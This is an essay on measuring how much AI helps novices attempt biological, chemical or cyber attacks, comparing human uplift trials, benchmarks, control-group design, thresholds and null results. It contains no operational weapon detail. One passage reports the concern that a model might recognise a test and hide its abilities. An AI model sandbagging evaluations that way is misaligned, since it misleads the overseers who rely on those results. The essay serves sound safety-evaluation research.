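AI systems can record every question participants ask and every answer they receive, which gives researchers better response-process evidence than most simulators do. Transcripts from Hong's trial showed, for example, that the AI's instructions were usable for cell culture but often wrong for cloning. Participants' opinions are harder to interpret. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it had helped, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

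Logs would weaken the case for a link between simulated and real misuse if they showed that the AI's help depended on something peculiar to the test. For example, a few of Zhang's participants found some benchmark questions posted online in full. AI might also answer questions about a harmless proxy but refuse the same questions about a real weapon. The models in Hong's study had no safety classifiers, so the result concerns what the models can do and doesn't show whether the public versions would give the same help. In Zhang's study, however, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite safeguards.

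Incentives affect both how hard people try and how honest they are. Zhang's team paid most participants in the written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, and argued that the control group therefore had little reason to cheat by using AI. But this arrangement also gave participants less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have. Paskov and colleagues note that performance bonuses would make motivation more realistic but could tempt the control group to cheat.

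Researchers could offer a bonus to a random half of each group, block AI on the control group's devices, and let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they had broken the rules. If the bonus greatly changed the effect of AI, a result from people paid by the hour would not be a reliable guide to how AI affects attackers.

Preregistered forecasts could show whether specialists consider a simulated task a useful proxy for real misuse. Before a trial, specialists could state how likely they think real misuse is and how each possible result would change their estimate. A specialist who would give the same estimate whether AI tripled the success rate or had no effect evidently doesn't consider the task a useful proxy. If most of them answered this way, the researchers should redesign the study before paying for it. The forecasts would also make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result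 afterwards as irrelevant. They wouldn't establish how risky AI is, because nobody could check the specialists' estimates of real misuse.

### What documented incidents can add

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks real incidents above every other kind of evidence, but warns that even they might be inconclusive. The first people to misuse AI in a biological attack will probably be almost capable of one already, so investigators would have to work out whether the attack would have happened without AI. Investigations of past biological attacks took years even without having to answer that question.

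Real cyber intrusions provide a partial criterion for judging simulated misuse. They are far more common than biological attacks, victims often have records of what the intruder did, and AI companies may have records of what the intruder asked. Researchers could compare the steps at which AI helped trial participants with the steps at which it helped real intruders. If intruders used AI mainly for work the trial left out, or kept failing at steps that participants completed easily with AI, the trial would be a poor model of real attacks.

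Incident records would still be biased, because they include only attacks that someone noticed. Suppose intruders make 100 attacks with AI and 100 without, and AI helps them hide. If defenders detect 40 of the attacks without AI and 20 of those with it, AI users will appear to account for a third of attacks instead of half. The records also can't show what the same intruders would have achieved without AI. They are therefore better for checking whether a simulated task is realistic than for estimating how much AI helps attackers.

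### Trials or benchmarks?

Luca Righetti of the research organisation METR, a senior author of Hong's trial, argued in February 2026 for running large trials about every six months. Four new leading models came out during Hong's trial, so a trial for every release is impractical. Companies would use benchmarks to test each new model, and the regular trials would show whether the benchmarks could be trusted. The plan depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once people have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

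Righetti calls trials perhaps "first among equals", but says it is unknown whether they over- or underestimate real effects. A trial might underestimate them because participants are slow to learn to use AI, or because other developers later build tools that make a model more useful. It could also overestimate them, for instance by supplying a working laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain. Several people reasonably lowered their estimates of current risk because of Hong's result, but Righetti doesn't think policymakers should rely on trials alone.

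SecureBio, whose researchers help build benchmarks, defends them as the best cheap and repeatable evidence, stronger than theoretical arguments but weaker than trials. Benchmarks may be most useful for ruling out dangers. If a model clearly lacks knowledge that an attack requires, it probably can't help a novice much with that part. This works only if the testers got the model's best possible performance. SecureBio warns that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and that wrongly ruling out a danger is much worse than a false alarm. Righetti adds that AI now outperforms experts on most biology benchmarks, so low scores can rule out fewer dangers than before.

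The two sides also give different cost estimates. SecureBio puts a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large trial at millions. Righetti puts Hong's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks. He sees the shortage of people who can run trials as a bigger obstacle than money. SecureBio's stronger point is that testing a new model on an existing benchmark is much cheaper than running another trial.

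SecureBio wants researchers to find "correlates of uplift", which are benchmark scores that track trial results, much as doctors use antibody levels to estimate whether a vaccine protects people. If participants in a trial failed because a model gave bad advice about one technique, researchers could write benchmark questions about that technique and test the next model on them. If the new model answered those questions well but helped participants in a later trial no more than the old one did, that would be evidence against the benchmark.

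Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores. Collecting ten trials would take five years at two trials a year, although testing several models in each trial would provide data faster. Even if a benchmark predicted trial results perfectly, it would still be unclear how well trials predict real misuse.

### Choosing the control group

The measured uplift from AI depends on which tools the control group can use. Hong's team let people without AI read online forums but not post questions, and blocked email and messaging. Critics object that a real novice would ask strangers for help. The restrictions made it easier to isolate the effect of AI, but they may have made success without it harder than it is outside the study. Researchers could allow both groups more of these tools and still give AI to only one. The measured uplift would probably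 shrink if people on a forum could give the same help as AI.

As AI spreads into search engines and other software, a control group without AI becomes less realistic. Suppose 6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 12% with an older AI model and 14% with a new one. The success rate with the new model is 2.3 times the rate with the internet alone, but only 1.17 times the rate with the older model. The first ratio is relevant to a government that wants to know how much AI has changed the overall risk, and the second to a company deciding whether one more release increases it.

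Researchers who compare each new model only with current models can miss a large cumulative increase, a danger one practitioner likened to boiling a frog. If each of six successive models raised the success rate by 20% over the last, every release would look like a small step, but together they would almost triple it. Researchers should probably also keep one fixed comparison, such as the ordinary internet without AI.

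### How much uplift should trigger safeguards?

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing performance with AI by performance without it. They say researchers should plan studies to detect the smallest effect that would worry them, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. Smaller effects require more participants. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, as in Hong's trial, about 55 people per group would give a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, but detecting a doubling would take more than 500.

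A ratio of 5 seems too high as a general rule. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine ratios from published studies, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5. The highest comes from the trial that contributed to Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, so the company acted on half the uplift in the paper's example.

Ratios of marks are also hard to compare between studies. If AI raises the average mark for a plan from 20 to 50, the ratio is 2.5. If the examiners had given every plan 20 extra marks for following the template, the averages would be 40 and 70 and the ratio 1.75, although AI had improved the plans by the same amount. Ratios of success rates avoid this problem, but they leave out how often people try:

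extra successes = number of attempts × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

With 20 attempts, a fivefold increase in the success rate, from 0.1% to 0.5%, would add 0.08 successes on average, while only a 1.5-fold increase, from 20% to 30%, would add two. If AI also encouraged more people to try, the total would rise further, but an uplift study can't measure that effect.

The threshold-exceedance framework that Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2026 combines several rules. Besides the test for material uplift, it requires expert ratings of AI-assisted plans to reach a minimum estimated chance of success, with the minimums taken from history. The table gives the figures for delivering a weapon, using the lower of the technical and operational experts' averages.

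| Type of weapon | Known plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Share in which plotters used an agent, which becomes the threshold | Experts' estimate for AI-assisted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 55% | 11% |
| Biological | 89 | 26% | 7% |
| Radiological | 42 | 7% | 23% |

History is a questionable basis for these thresholds. The chemical threshold is high because past plotters often managed to use an agent, but that is a poor reason to tolerate more help for future plotters. If AI raised the estimated chance of delivering a chemical weapon from 10% to 50%, the model would still fall below the threshold, and the increase would not count as uplift under the full framework. Amazon was more cautious than the rule, adding safeguards where results approached the thresholds as well as where they met them.

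The framework also uses a strict correction for multiple statistical comparisons, which reduces false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues instead emphasize avoiding missed detections, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one. They recommend reporting results both with and without such corrections. That seems right for deciding whether to investigate further, but a burdensome and lasting restriction needs stronger evidence.

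Companies currently write their own frameworks, and Gupta and colleagues' comparison shows how much the wording varies. For example, OpenAI's refers to "novice actors", and only Amazon's explicitly requires that the help make a weapon reliably achievable. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set thresholds for mandatory review, and government AI institutes to keep secure records of results across companies. Specialists can estimate how often AI would help an attacker succeed, but how much risk the public should bear is a political judgement that a company profiting from a release shouldn't make alone.

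Whoever sets the threshold, safeguards need to be ready before a trial shows it has been crossed. Righetti notes that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. He recommends building and testing safeguards early, which also gives developers time to reduce how often a model refuses legitimate scientific questions.

### A null result on one route

A trial may find no significant uplift because the researchers tested too few people. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend using an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. By that standard, Hong's trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase on tasks like these, but not against a doubling.

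Even a trial that ruled out any important effect would do so only for the route it tested. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of success by route A, with or without AI. By route B, the chance is 0.5% without AI and 6% with it. Researchers might sensibly test route A, because it is the better route without AI, and correctly find no uplift. But an attacker with AI would choose route B, which would raise the chance of success from 2% to 6%.

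To support a broader claim of safety, researchers would have to show that the untested routes share an obstacle that AI doesn't help people overcome. For example, if every known route required the same difficult laboratory technique, repeated tests that found no benefit from AI on that technique would be evidence about all the routes. Researchers would need to repeat the tests as models improved and people got better at using them, and check that AI hadn't made a route without that obstacle practical.
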